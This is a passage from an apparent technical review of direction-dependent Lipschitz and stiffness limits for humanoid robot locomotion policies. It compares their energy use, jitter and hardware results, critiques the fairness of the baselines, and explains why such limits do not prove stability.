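| No Lipschitz limit | 4.13 ± 1.94 | 1.68 ± 0.51 | 5.35 ± 1.13 | 7.58 ± 10.74 |

According to the text, the direction-dependent policies used more energy than the scalar one because of extra effort in the legs, but in the table their mean energy is 2% to 6% lower. With spreads of 3 to 5, neither higher nor lower energy use is well supported. All four limited policies used about a third less energy on average than the policy without a limit.

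Compared with the scalar limit, the direction-dependent limits reduced mean action jitter by 9% to 14% but increased jitter in joint velocity and torque. The standard deviation of action jitter differed more, at 7.00 for the scalar limit and at most 0.28 for the others. Because jitter can't be negative, a standard deviation that large with a mean of 3.52 requires at least one value about five times the mean or higher. A few robots under the scalar limit may have been close to losing control, which would fit He and Nakamura's remark that 2.0 was near the threshold.

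### Tests on the real robot

On the physical G1, He and Nakamura dropped a 2.5 kg weight tied to the robot's right hand. With the soft hand setting, the hand settled in 1.2 seconds instead of the baseline policy's 2.4, and high-frequency vibration had about a tenth of the baseline's energy. In another test, the robot stepped in place with one foot landing on a foam pad. Its body's typical rotation speed fell from 0.472 to 0.247, and its horizontal acceleration fell from 4.859 to 3.885.

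Both hardware tables compare the new method only with a baseline that has no Lipschitz limit. He and Nakamura had also removed that baseline's penalty on action jitter and cut its penalties on joint speed, acceleration and torque to a tenth. The scalar limit or ordinary smoothness rewards might have achieved part or all of the improvement.

The experiments also don't isolate the effect of direction. The soft hand setting was 200 N/m in all three directions. The new method replaces the scalar limit with a matrix, but it also limits stiffness instead of slope. In the one-joint example, switching from slope to stiffness is enough to make the joint softer than its servo. A fairer test would use the same robot to compare a stiffness limit that is equal in all directions with one that varies by direction.

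The evidence is better for treating parts of the body differently, though it concerns limits on motion, not on slopes. In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) set tight limits on the speed, acceleration, torque and action changes of a G1's arms and looser ones for its legs and waist. In simulation, the arms' action rate was 0.83 with separate limits and 1.63 with a similar method that applied the leg limits everywhere. The legs also moved more smoothly, with an action rate of 5.99 compared with 6.70. Adding a penalty that starts before a limit is reached lowered the arm and leg rates to 0.65 and 5.02. The gradient penalty of Chen and colleagues gave 1.76 and 8.75, but Panchal and colleagues didn't test it on the real robot.

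### Why a stiffness limit doesn't prove stability

Like a Lipschitz limit, an upper limit on stiffness can't show that a robot will stay upright, because ankles with no stiffness also satisfy it. If only the ankles hold up a rigid 35 kg robot whose centre of mass is 0.7 m above them, their combined stiffness must exceed about 240 N·m per radian. A real policy also takes the body's tilt as input and can use it to balance, but He and Nakamura's limit doesn't cover that response. They acknowledge that the limit also omits the response to joint velocities, and they leave damping for future work.

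Even for the slopes it covers, the stiffness limit is a penalty averaged over sampled states. A bound built into the network would not depend on samples, but it would limit only the size of the slopes. The stiffness limit is also used only in the training loss, whereas Jin and Lavaei combine their slope intervals with a model of the plant.

In *ContractionPPO*, Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a legged robot together with a network that defines a distance between states. They used this network to certify that trajectories of the simulated closed loop approach each other exponentially. They also tested the policy on a real quadruped under strong pushes, but the certificate applies only to the simulated robot.
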